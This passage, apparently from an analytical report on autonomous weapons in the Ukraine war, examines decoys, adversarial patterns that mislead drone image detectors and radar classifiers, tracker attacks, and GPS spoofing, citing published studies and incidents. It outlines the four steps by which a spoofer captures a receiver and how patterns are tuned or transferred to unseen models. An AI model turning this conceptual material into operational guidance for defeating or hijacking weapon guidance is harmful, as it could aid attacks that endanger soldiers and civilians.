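On the ground, decoys look much less cost-effective. High-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, according to the War on the Rocks essay. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, puts the price of a mass-produced FPV drone at $400, excluding special sensors and explosives. At that price, the enemy would have to use 25 drones against a $10,000 inflatable to spend as much as its owner did. The same calculation for other weapons follows, using the prices in the essay and the reported $6,000 for a Hornet.

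| Weapon that attacks the decoy | Price each | Number needed to repay a $10,000 decoy | Number needed to repay a $100,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic FPV drone | $400 | 25 | 250 |
| FPV drone with thermal camera (2024) | $2,500 | 4 | 40 |
| Hornet | $6,000 | 2 | 17 |
| Javelin anti-tank missile (2021) | $216,717 | 1 | 1 |

Inflatable decoys were good value against Javelins but are poor value against cheap drones. A $10,000 inflatable tank has to draw 25 basic FPV drones, at $400 each, before the attacker has spent as much as the decoy cost. The Czech manufacturer Inflatech says that its models last for at least 50 uses, according to Zerkalo.az's *Из-за войны в Украине спрос на надувные советские танки подскочил на 30%*, but 25 explosions would damage a nylon tank more than being set up 50 times. Onboard recognition changes this calculation only when it makes the weapon more expensive.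 Two Hornets are enough to match the decoy's price, but The Fourth Law's $150 lock module raises the price of a basic FPV drone only to $550, so the decoy would still have to draw 19 of them.

Most ground decoys have to justify their cost by protecting something else. If a $1 million gun is surrounded by three $10,000 inflatables that nobody can tell from the real one, a single drone has a one-in-four chance of hitting the gun. On average, $30,000 worth of decoys then saves $750,000. But an enemy with four drones can attack all four objects for $1,600. In that case, the decoys only delay the enemy for as long as it takes to use three more drones. They are still worth their cost if the crew uses that time to drive the gun away.

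That calculation assumes that the four attackers divide the targets between them, as pilots watching one another's video would. Four unsupervised drones with the same software, arriving from the same direction, might all choose the same inflatable. Because their mistakes would be correlated, one good decoy could use up far more drones than its owner would expect. This would make decoys more useful against onboard target selection than against people, though there is no field evidence of this.

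The essay in War on the Rocks suggests that a decoy meant only to use up FPV drones should cost a fraction of $400. Its author knows of no documented case of disposable emitters that cheap. The cheapest Chinese replicas come near that price, though they copy only shape.

### How good a decoy must be

Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two American air-defence officers, argue for decoys of middling quality. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, they describe how Ukrainian crews protect Patriot systems with copies made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones that send low-resolution video, so a copy only needs to look right from altitude. Russian analysts may later notice wooden missiles in the footage of a strike, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move.

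A team stays near the decoy Patriot to move its fake radar and launchers, and after a strike people tend the wreck so that Russian analysts believe they hit a real system. The real Patriot units keep their radio emissions to a minimum, so a silent decoy looks natural.

The officers' main evidence of success is that Russia has claimed to destroy more systems than Ukraine had received. Russia said by May 2025 that it had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and claimed as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Russia also reported destroying 35 American HIMARS rocket launchers by early 2023, when Ukraine had received 20, according to Zerkalo.az. Decoys would explain these figures, but so would exaggeration or counting a damaged launcher as a whole system. Mykola Oleshchuk, then head of Ukraine's air force, provided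 better support in 2024 when he said that Russian missiles had hit decoy Patriots and aircraft, although he too had an interest in saying so. Berliner Zeitung relayed his account from Reuters.

Clarum, the maker of Mockingbird, disagrees. It says that experienced Russian drone operators can recognise decoys that emit no radio signals and don't waste ammunition on them. Clarum has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product that supplies the missing signals, but both accounts could be right about different equipment. A dummy command post that never transmits is suspicious because real command posts transmit throughout the day, whereas a silent dummy Patriot battery is less suspicious because a real one under strict radio discipline transmits little.

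A 2019 article in War on the Rocks goes further than Alexander and Burlison and argues that decoys need not convince anybody. An army could mix dummies, false signal traffic and deliberately arranged real equipment until neither people nor machines could make sense of what they detected. It could also add artificial oddities to its genuine signals, so that the enemy never collected clean, real examples for training.

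An analyst confused in this way can wait or send another drone for a closer look, but a weapon without a human link has to attack or fly on. Confusion would therefore cause false strikes or missed targets, depending on the weapon's threshold for attacking, and only the missed targets would help the army that was hiding.

### Whether software raises or lowers the bar

Nearly everything known about decoy quality concerns how well decoys fool people, such as analysts, pilots and radar crews. Fog Defence gives an eyewitness account from Pokrovsk, where soldiers walked out of a bunker within two minutes of a fake radio call, which was how the author's unit learned that the Russians held the position. The essay also discusses the effect of decoys on automated classifiers, but as a proposal, not something the author has observed.

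Software is probably easier to deceive than a human observer. The tow truck, the crew and the daily routine around a fake Patriot are there to convince someone who watches the site for hours. A drone that detects a shape a kilometre away and dives on it doesn't check for these things, so the deceiver could leave them out. Models trained on civilian pictures may also do badly on military vehicles, and recognising those vehicles remains "a considerable challenge", according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026).

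How much detail a decoy needs depends on how narrow the weapon's target category is. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested a detector on telling apart 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 real training photographs of each. Several of the vehicles share the same barrel, turret, hull and tracks, so the detector has to rely on finer cues, which camouflage can cover. The paper is about hiding real vehicles, but the need for finer cues also affects decoys. If a weapon must attack only one model of howitzer, a decoy has to reproduce those cues, but if the target category is "armoured vehicle", a box with a barrel and a turret may have most of the features the weapon looks for.

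Software could also reject a dummy that would fool a person. A wooden launcher may be so unlike anything in the training data that the detector scores it too low for the weapon to attack. Inflatech has trouble with thin parts of its inflatable decoys, such as antennas and gun barrels, and props up the barrels with aluminium tubes. A person might overlook a slightly odd barrel, but a detector might not if its training made it rely heavily on barrels. The people inflating the tank have no way of knowing how much a detector relies on them.

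Retraining threatens decoys as it does paint schemes. The Fog Defence essay supposes that a new kind of decoy works only until the other side has trained its software on confirmed fakes. Inflatables from one factory should be especially easy for software to learn, since they share the same seams and proportions. According to Focus, the Chinese radar specialist Xu Jin said in March 2026 that AI was improving radar's ability to follow and identify many drones at once, but that the technology was not yet mature. If that work succeeds, a reflector that gives a foam drone a convincing radar return may no longer be enough.

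A decoy's surroundings and behaviour probably need to be less convincing to fool software than to fool a person, at least when the software is on a drone with one camera and a few seconds to decide. How convincing the decoy must look varies from one recogniser to the next, and the deceiver can't inspect the recogniser. That favours putting out several cheap, different dummies over perfecting one.

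When an unsupervised drone wrecks one dummy and ignores another, the soldiers who placed them can see which one worked, and they know that no person on the other side made the choice. The army that launched the drone may not know there was a decoy it could use to retrain its software.

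## Patterns that mislead image classifiers

A decoy works by resembling a target, but an adversarial pattern may resemble nothing at all. A person might see only a truck in odd paint. Researchers have published many experiments with such patterns, mostly on civilian cars and detectors. The stripes on Russian army trucks are apparently also meant to mislead classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether they work. The civilian experiments are the best available guide to the stripes' effect, though not a very close one.

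### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

In training, a classifier will use any feature that separates the pictures labelled "truck" from the rest, including textures that no person would think of as part of a truck. It learns a boundary between trucks and everything else in the space of all possible images. Its confidence mostly reflects an image's distance from that boundary, which has little to do with how closely the image resembles the training pictures. An image that looks nothing like a truck can therefore lie far on the truck side and be labelled "truck" with 95 per cent confidence.

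Small changes to many pixels can change a classifier's decision, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the software multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and converts the total into a confidence score. A total of −2 gives 12 per cent confidence that the picture contains a truck, and a total of +3 gives 95 per cent. Someone who knows the weights can brighten each pixel that has a positive weight by 5 per cent of the full brightness range, and darken the others by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0005 to the total, but together they add 5, which raises the confidence from 12 per cent to 95 per cent. Making the opposite changes to a picture of a truck that scores 95 per cent would lower its score to 12 per cent.

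If someone who doesn't know the weights raises or lowers each of the same pixels at random, by the same amount, the changes almost cancel out. They typically move the total by about 0.05, and the score stays at 12 per cent.

Many real classifiers respond to small changes much as a simple sum would, although they are more complex. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues credit a team led by Christian Szegedy with first showing that changes too small for people to notice could make image-recognition networks give wrong labels with high confidence.

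The two changes in the example make the picture equally strange, but only the one that uses the weights pushes it in a chosen direction. Unusual paint can make a truck out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on, so that the model's output is unreliable. But the truck's owner can't choose the error. The software might miss the truck, assign it to another category or still detect it as a truck. A tuned pattern is designed to cause one particular error, and designing it requires either the model or a good substitute.

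### One pattern for many views

Nobody can paint individual pixels onto a truck, because each pixel covers a different patch of the truck whenever the drone moves. Whoever designs the pattern doesn't know the angle, distance or light in which a camera will record it either. The usual answer is to look for one pattern that works on average. A computer renders the object with a candidate pattern under many conditions, runs the detector on each picture, adjusts the pattern to make the detector do worse, and repeats. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, write the problem in roughly this form:

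$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L(F(T,c),\,y)\big]$$

T is the pattern, and c is one set of conditions drawn from the range C that the designer considers. F is the detector's output for the object in those conditions, y is the correct answer, and L decreases as the detector gets worse at giving that answer. 𝔼 is the average over all the conditions.

A pattern with a high average success rate can still fail badly in some conditions. If a pattern hides a truck from eight of ten points along a drone's approach, its success rate is 80 per cent, but the drone passes through all ten points and so has two chances to detect the truck. Lou and colleagues therefore search for the conditions in which a pattern does worst and concentrate on those. On real objects, their patterns reduced detectors' precision by about 6 per cent more than the best rival method did. They also attribute part of the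 problem to the simulators that most designers use, which simplify light and materials.

A pattern meant to hide a truck has to work along most of the weapon's approach, but one meant to make a harmless object register as a target only has to work for as long as the weapon needs to lock on. Most recent physical experiments concern hiding, so they provide evidence about missed targets. Patterns that draw false strikes are possible in principle, and the turtle that software classified as a rifle is a laboratory example, but there is much less evidence on how they would work outdoors.

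### Printed patches from the air

In 2021 Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests of printed patterns filmed from above. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used civilian detector, to find cars in overhead pictures. With full access to the detector, they tuned patterns to lower its confidence that a car was present. One design was a poster-sized sheet for the car's roof, and the other was a set of long strips on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle. They filmed a grey, a white and a blue car from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres.

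The table gives the average fall in the detector's confidence. "On screen" means that the researchers pasted the pattern into existing photographs. The random patterns were the same size and show how much confidence falls just from covering part of the scene.

| Pattern and place | Random, on screen | Tuned, on screen | Tuned, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
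| Ground strips, street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof sheet, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The ground strips did better than the roof sheet on screen and worse in the street. The roof sheet lost nothing in the street, but its effect in the car park varied widely. The white car, parked in sunlight with a sheet on its roof, lost about 70 per cent of its score in the street and only 25 per cent in the car park. The camera was higher over the car park, and the researchers had tuned a separate pattern for each place, so the cause of the difference is unclear. (Their text puts the largest fall at 85 per cent, but the largest in their results is 80.)

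A weapon can still attack a target after a pattern lowers the classifier's confidence. Without any pattern, the cars in the car park scored above 0.9. If a car starts at 0.92, a fall of 25 per cent leaves it at 0.69, and a fall of 80 per cent leaves it at 0.18. A weapon that attacks anything above 0.5 would still attack the car after the smaller fall but not after the larger one. With a threshold of 0.7, it would not attack in either case, so raising the threshold to avoid false strikes also makes it easier for a pattern to protect a target.

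Woo and Lee (2026) studied the question again in June, also with YOLOv3, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In digital tests, their tuned roof sheet cut the detector's confidence by 73 per cent and their ground strips cut it by 86 per cent, close to the 2021 figures. For printed patches, they reproduce and cite the 2021 measurements, so the finding that a printed roof sheet works better than printed strips still depends on the same three cars.

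The paper's explanation is sensible, though. The strips exploit the detector's reliance on a car's surroundings, and small placement errors or a change of viewpoint disturb that relationship. A sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays in view.

Woo and Lee also reported the detector's overall accuracy at finding cars, using a standard score that penalises both missed cars and false alarms. The score was 56 per cent on unaltered pictures and fell to 6 per cent with the tuned roof sheet. A random roof sheet lowered it to 20 per cent, almost three-quarters of the drop caused by the tuned sheet, so random patterns look much more effective by this score than by the confidence figures. Simulated bad weather, with no pattern on the car, lowered the score to 34 per cent.

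The distances in these tests are short for a weapon. A diving Hornet covers 60 metres in about a second, and its operator usually locks on from several hundred metres away. With the same lens, a roof sheet fills about one-seventieth as much of the picture at 500 metres as at 60. A pattern tuned for close views may therefore blur into a smudge at the range where the software detects and locks on. By the time the camera can resolve the pattern, the weapon may have stopped using a detector.

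### Fooling a model that the deceiver has never had

Du and colleagues worked in a white-box setting, where the deceiver has the model. An army facing enemy drones would normally have to work without access to their model, in a black-box setting. The usual workaround is to tune the pattern on other models and hope that the effect transfers to the enemy's.

A pattern that fools one detector often doesn't fool another, because it can exploit quirks in that detector's decision boundary. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, found that camouflage tuned on a single detector lost much of its effect on detectors with a different design. They tuned theirs in a driving simulator on four dissimilar detectors at once, so that it had to exploit weaknesses all four shared.

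They then covered a 1:18 factory model of a car in patterned film and photographed it from various angles and distances and in different conditions. They counted an attack as a success if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50 per cent.

| Detectors | Success in the simulator | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used for tuning | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Others of the older convolutional design | 82.1% | 72.8% |
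| Others of the newer transformer design | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The pattern was about ten percentage points less effective on the model car than in the simulator, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones. Detectors not used in the tuning were slightly easier to fool than the four that were. This may be because the four, chosen to differ from one another, included some that are hard to fool.

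The result is a reason not to assume that a detector is safe because it is secret, but it is weaker evidence about trucks. A clean model wrapped in smooth film has no mud, cargo or camouflage net. The simulated camera was never more than 40 metres away or 50 degrees above the horizon, which suits the self-driving cars and security cameras the researchers had in mind, but not a drone in a steep dive. All the detectors had learned to recognise ordinary cars.

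Liu and colleagues also tuned one pattern to fool both an object detector and a program that estimates depth from a single picture. The detector's precision fell from 94 per cent to 46 per cent, and the error in estimated depth was seven times as large as with a pattern tuned only against detectors. If a drone's detector is checked by a second program that uses the same camera to detect solid objects, one pattern can mislead both, so the check isn't independent.

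### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a picture of the ground. Paint makes little difference to this picture, but a metal reflector adds a bright spot. People find these pictures hard to interpret, so users are likely to rely on software, and a deceiver has less need to make the reflectors inconspicuous.

The *SAIPAS* simulations used real radar images of ten types of vehicle, from a 1990s American military dataset, and added the calculated echoes of small reflectors placed on and around each vehicle. The classifier correctly identified 99.6 per cent of the unaltered test images. In all but the random case below, a computer chose the reflectors' positions and could test them on the classifier.

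| Simulated case | Images misread |
|---|---|
| One reflector, direction of the radar known exactly | 99.2% |
| Four reflectors, direction unknown, tuned on views 10 degrees apart | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors, direction unknown, tuned on views 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |
| Four reflectors at random positions | 7.4% |

The figure of 99.2 per cent comes from testing on the same images used for tuning, so it is close to an upper limit. The 37 per cent case is more like the situation of a deceiver who has only a few pictures. The random case is the most informative, because its four reflectors covered every direction and were as bright as the tuned ones, yet had little effect. The classifier was fairly robust to strange bright spots in general but vulnerable to them in particular places.

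Some reflector arrangements tuned to fool one classifier also fooled others, with success rates of up to 76.9 per cent, although one type of classifier was consistently harder to fool.

An image counts as misread if the classifier assigns it to any wrong category, and nearly all ten categories are military vehicles. Reading a T-72 tank as a T-62 tank therefore counts as a success, although it would not protect the crew if the weapon was programmed to attack tanks. The simulation also ignores echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and the way parts of the scene block one another. If the vehicle moves away from reflectors on the ground, someone has to set them up again. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack against a radar in flight.

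### Misleading the tracker after lock-on

After lock-on, the software only has to match the target's appearance from frame to frame, so a pattern designed to fool a classifier may have no effect. But the matching can be attacked too, and in *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) did so with an umbrella.

Researchers studied camera drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. Such a drone estimates the distance from the size of the box its tracking software draws around the person. If the box gets smaller, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. The researchers put a pattern on an umbrella that made the software draw too small a box. The drone kept closing in until it crashed or was near enough for someone to catch it with a net gun.

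The attack succeeded every time in flight tests on a drone that the researchers had built, when they had full knowledge of its tracking software. It also drew in three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, whose software the researchers did not have. The second result matters more because anyone can buy these drones.

These drones followed people from within 20 metres and carried no weapons. The effect also pulls the drone closer, which nobody under attack would want if it carried a warhead. Older experiments, in which a pattern made tracking software lose its target or drift onto something else, may be more relevant to weapons. Xie and colleagues consider losing the target a temporary nuisance, because the operator can select it again.

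That reasoning depends on the link. If jamming has cut it, the operator cannot select the target again, and a lost lock may end the attack or leave the weapon following whatever is nearby. The operator's only look at the target also came before the umbrella opened, so a good choice protects against decoys that were already in place when the lock began, but not against a pattern that appears afterwards.

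### Tyres, stripes and swirls

In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers at Engels, an air base where painted silhouettes of aircraft had also appeared. Observers wondered whether the tyres were meant to stop small explosives dropped by drones, mask the aircraft's heat, or confuse software that compares a camera image with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave some support to the last idea when she said that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft from above. She gave no figures, and her remark doesn't establish what the Russians intended.

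Tyres are a crude way of breaking up an outline, and laying them out requires no knowledge of any particular model. In 2026 Russian units in occupied Ukraine painted supply trucks with zebra stripes, and later some with swirls. The striped trucks seem to follow the same idea as the tyres. The experts who discussed the stripes with RFE/RL treated them as a problem for recognition software, which is plausible. Nothing public shows that anyone tuned either design against a Ukrainian model or any other.

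Painted stripes and swirls are unlikely to have been optimised to mislead a classifier. The optimised patches in the published studies are irregular mixtures of colour that need accurate printing, whereas a soldier can paint stripes with a roller. An optimiser restricted to two colours and simple shapes might also produce something like stripes or swirls, so appearance alone doesn't show whether a pattern was optimised. If such a pattern does mislead a classifier, the simpler explanation is that the paint differs from the images the classifier was trained on.

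If that is right, the closest published comparison is the random patterns in the patch studies. On screen, these usually cut a detector's confidence by a fifth to a half, compared with 71 to 88 per cent for most tuned patterns. That could be enough to save a truck that the software only just recognised, but it would make no difference to one with a high score. Woo and Lee found a much larger drop in accuracy with a random roof sheet, which suggests that crude paint might do better. However, their tests used civilian cars and one detector, and a sheet of random colours on a car roof is not much like stripes down the side of a truck.

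The change from stripes to swirls is hard to interpret. Ukrainian developers may have retrained their software on the stripes, or the crews may not have known whether the stripes worked and tried something else. Either would produce a similar pattern of changes.

The paint may help the attacker. No ordinary civilian truck has zebra stripes, so an operator who sees them can tell that the truck is military. Software that has learned to recognise the stripes could use them in the same way.

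Neither army has published a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks on the same road over the same weeks, which would be a useful field measurement. Nobody appears to have published results from a much easier test, running public detectors on photographs of the trucks. That test would show only how those detectors behave, but it would give some idea of whether the stripes do more than a random pattern.

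### What a wrecked drone can give away

Ukrainian specialists could read the target list of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia because its module was not encrypted. If specialists also recover a working copy of the recogniser from a wreck, a deceiver can use a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. Du and colleagues list reverse-engineering as one way an attacker might get full knowledge of a detector. Xie and colleagues suggest buying the same drone and taking its software apart. An army can't buy the enemy's drones, but it has many wrecks to examine instead.

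With a copy, the deceiver could calculate which changes lower the score most, as in the example with the pixel weights, and test thousands of patterns on a computer before painting a truck. Decoy makers could find out which parts of a dummy affect detection most. Either could also read off the threshold for attacking and the list of categories. The list might be more useful than any pattern, because if it contains propane tanks, for example, somebody could cover or move them.

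A copy of the recogniser helps an attacker less if patterns tuned on other models also work against it. Liu and colleagues' patterns did at least as well against detectors that had not been used for tuning as against those that had, which suggests that a skilled team can achieve most of the effect without recovering a wreck. A copy would probably help more if the team were less skilled or the recogniser had little in common with public models. Many weapons may use recognisers that are close to public models. If a manufacturer has adapted a freely available detector, as a small company might well do, an enemy already has access to a similar model. Du and colleagues count a detector taken from open-source software as another case in which an attacker could have full knowledge.

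A copied model may also be out of date, because a wreck contains the software the weapon was launched with. Ukraine's units use dozens of different AI systems, and a pattern tuned against one might fail against another used on the same road. Even with a copied model, the pattern still has to work when it is printed or painted, when it is dirty, in changing light and on a camera several hundred metres away.

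No public account of the Zaporizhzhia drone mentions investigators getting the recogniser running, or anyone using a captured model to design a pattern. If someone did design one this way, the army that launched the drones would have trouble noticing, because without video a successful pattern would look much like jamming, bad weather or a road without trucks.

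## False position signals and navigation without satellites

An enemy can also change where a weapon looks without interfering with its camera or classifier. Many long-range drones steer by satellite navigation, and some begin searching for targets only when they calculate that they have reached the place their users chose. If an enemy falsifies that position, the weapon can search the wrong town even if its recogniser is perfect.

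### How a receiver comes to accept a false position

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by measuring how long precise time signals take to arrive from several satellites some 20,000 kilometres away (The Independent, *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones*, 2026). It converts each delay into a distance and calculates the point that fits all the distances. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

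A drone's software can switch to another way of navigating when jamming stops the satellite receiver from reporting a position. Spoofing may not trigger that switch, because the receiver accepts the imitation signals and keeps reporting a position.

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, described how a spoofer built at the University of Texas captured a receiver. In outline, it took four steps:

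1. The spoofer imitates the signals that the drone is already receiving, closely enough that the two sets line up.
2. The imitations become slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver starts following them. The reported position is still right, so nothing jumps.
3. The imitations change gradually, and the reported position moves away from the true one.
4. The autopilot corrects an error that doesn't exist. If the receiver reports that the drone is 3 kilometres east of its route, the autopilot flies it 3 kilometres west.

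A University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys tested GPS spoofing on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was an unmodified civilian Hornet Mini, unrelated to the strike drone of similar name. It was hovering about 18 metres up when false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away made its receiver report that it was rising. The drone descended to compensate. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone in this way.

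The false satellite signals misled the drone about its height even though it measured height with an altimeter, not the satellite height reading. Its software used the satellite reading of vertical speed to predict the drone's next position, so the false speed entered the height estimate. A second sensor is not an independent check if the software mixes false data into the estimate that the sensor is supposed to correct.

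Shepard and colleagues reported controlling the drone in three dimensions for only a short time. They wrote that making a drone crash is fairly easy but steering it precisely is difficult, because the attacker has to know its true position at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. An enemy who wants a weapon to miss therefore has a much simpler job than one who wants it to hit a particular building.

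Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link, leaving it to fly home on GPS alone, and had then fed it false coordinates until it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues called the claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Even if the engineer's account is false, the sequence he described matters for unsupervised weapons, because a pilot who still had video might have noticed the wrong landscape.

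More recent tests show that false position signals still work on receivers in the open air. At Jammertest, an annual Norwegian exercise on disrupted navigation, organisers gave a helicopter's receiver a false track out to sea for 40 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026).

### The usual protections

Encryption is the strongest protection against imitation, because an enemy without the key cannot produce a convincing military signal, though it can still jam the real one. Some experts suggested that Iran might have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones, which would work if the drone's makers had programmed it to fall back on civilian signals. Without that fallback, the spoofed signals would not mislead the drone, but jamming would leave it with no satellite position.

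Directional antennas use several small elements to reduce reception from the direction of an interfering transmitter while still receiving satellites overhead. Russia fits them to its Shahed attack drones, and Anokhin gives 16-element antennas as one reason the share of launched drones that hit something rose from about 3 per cent in January 2025 to 17 per cent in December. He also lists shorter routes, onboard cameras with modems and the large number of drones, so the figures don't show how much the antennas contributed. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out a weakness in an earlier Russian receiver, the Kometa-M. It can detect jamming, but he told Vakulina (2024), in *Lost and spoofed*, that spoofing is "more subtle".

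Receivers can also check the signals themselves for signs of interference. According to Shepard and colleagues, an alarm for unusual signal strength will usually miss imitations that are only slightly stronger than the originals, and a check for distorted signals can confuse an attack with ordinary reflections. They wanted regulators to require heavier civilian drones to resist spoofing, or at least to detect it and then navigate by other means, but they thought no defence was foolproof.

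The most common cross-check uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up these measurements to estimate how far the drone has travelled since its last known position. An enemy can't alter the measurements by radio, but small errors build up with distance. If the satellite position and the inertial estimate disagree by more than the expected error, the software can reject the satellite position.

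How well this check works depends on how much error the software expects in the drone's own estimate of its position. Oleh Katkov, an analyst at the Ukrainian firm Defense Express, told Kyiv Post that without satellite signals, wind can push a Shahed off course by as much as 5 kilometres in every 100. At 180 kilometres an hour, an uncorrected side wind of 9 kilometres an hour would be enough to do this. Software that allows for this much error has to tolerate a disagreement of 5 kilometres after a flight of 100, so a false position that gradually moved 3 kilometres from the true one would pass the check. To catch it, the drone would need an estimate accurate to better than 3 per cent of the distance flown, or a fresh position from another source.

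### How a false position moves the permitted area

A weapon's calculated position often determines when it begins target recognition. In Ukraine's newer medium-range drones, onboard systems take over navigation and targeting when the drone reaches a designated target grid, the Ministry of Defence said in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Similarly, when an area limit is set before launch, the software compares the calculated position with stored boundaries and allows an attack only inside them.

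Suppose a commander permits a weapon to attack tanks within 1 kilometre of a crossroads, and false signals shift its calculated position by 3 kilometres. When the software calculates that the weapon is above the crossroads, the weapon is really 3 kilometres away. The circle in which the software allows attacks shifts by the same distance, so it lies wholly outside the intended one, with 1 kilometre between their nearest edges. While the weapon is in the displaced circle, the software will calculate that it is inside its permitted area.

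The table shows how much of the area that the weapon actually searches still lies inside the area that the commander chose.

| Shift in calculated position | Permitted circle of 1 km radius | Permitted circle of 5 km radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 69% | 94% |
| 1 km | 39% | 87% |
| 2 km | 0% | 75% |
| 3 km | 0% | 62% |

When false position signals shift the circle within which a weapon may attack, a larger circle keeps more of its area inside the intended limits. However, a circle of 5 kilometres' radius covers 25 times as much ground as one of 1 kilometre, and the weapon could attack anywhere in it even without interference. Tight limits protect people most when navigation works, but a smaller shift is enough to move them entirely off the intended area.

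If the displaced circle contains a tank belonging to the commander's own army, the classifier can correctly label it "tank" and the weapon can attack it. If the circle contains no tanks, every match will be an error. If the weapon passes 20 farm vehicles and each has a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken for a tank, as in the earlier example, the weapon has a 64 per cent chance of attacking one of them.

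False position signals have little effect once an operator has locked the weapon onto a target, because the software then follows an image of the target. Spoofing does the most damage when the weapon selects its own target, because identification then depends partly on searching the right area.

### Drones that went astray, 2024–2026

In the documented cases, drones flew to the wrong place, but most were probably aimed at set coordinates rather than recognising targets themselves. These cases show how well false or missing signals can divert a drone, although the cause of a given diversion is often uncertain. No public account describes a spoofed weapon that then recognised and attacked something in the wrong area.

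Ukraine appears to have spoofed Russian Shaheds on a large scale in 2024. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, told Vakulina that 9 Russian drones flew into Belarus in July, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Hardie said the drones went there rather than straight back to Russia because spoofers have to turn a drone gradually, as a sudden reversal would be suspicious. Over the same months, Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed their phones in Russia or Belarus. This is good evidence of spoofing, since jamming alone should leave a phone without a position, not place it in another country.

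The number of drones Ukraine recorded as "lost", meaning that they neither reached a target nor fell to air defences, is a poor measure of how often spoofing worked. Ukraine put 23 of 105 Russian drones in this category on 2 October 2024 and 50 of 110 two months later, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine repels Russia's massive nighttime attack involving 78 drones* suggested that some were unarmed decoys that had run out of fuel. Ukraine's totals are also hard to reconcile with the Belarusian count. Between August 2024 and the start of March 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, Ukraine recorded 15,011 launches, 5,250 lost drones and only 156 that returned to Russia or Belarus. The monitors had already counted 239 flights into Belarus by the end of November. Some of those drones may have flown back into Ukraine, or Ukraine may have recorded them as lost.

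Katkov said that Shaheds follow their compasses when jamming cuts off satellite signals. One that had turned round, he said, hit a high-rise building in the Russian city of Belgorod. If he is right, a Russian drone hit Russian civilians without anyone sending it a false position.

In 2026 most of the stray drones were Ukrainian. They began to come down in neighbouring countries when Ukraine was attacking the oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga on the Gulf of Finland. Governments named a cause within days, but investigators took months and established less than the governments had claimed. The table separates the investigators' findings from the governments' claims.

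| Incident | What officials established | What remains alleged or presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hits a power plant chimney at Auvere, Estonia, 25 March | Neither the drone's origin nor the exact circumstances | That it was a Ukrainian drone diverted by Russian interference |
| Four armed drones come down in Finland, March and April | Ukrainian origin; jamming combined with the weather | That Russia steered them there on purpose |
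| Drone hits an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, 7 May | Ukrainian origin | That Russia deliberately diverted it |

The Auvere case shows how quickly a presumption can be treated as fact. Estonia's prime minister said in March that the drone was part of a Ukrainian counterattack on Russia, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, was more careful and called Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. Prosecutors consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a forensic examination, but the explosion had left too little to identify the drone, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone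 incident* (2026) reported that they had closed the case by 23 October.

The firmest finding comes from Finland. *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026) reports that Finnish police and border guards said in September that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had thrown four Ukrainian drones off course. All four carried explosives, and one exploded when it hit trees. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that investigators could reconstruct the route only over the Gulf of Finland. Ukraine did not tell them where the flights had begun. Their explanation does not require false signals, because a drone that has lost its position and is holding a heading in a side wind will drift.

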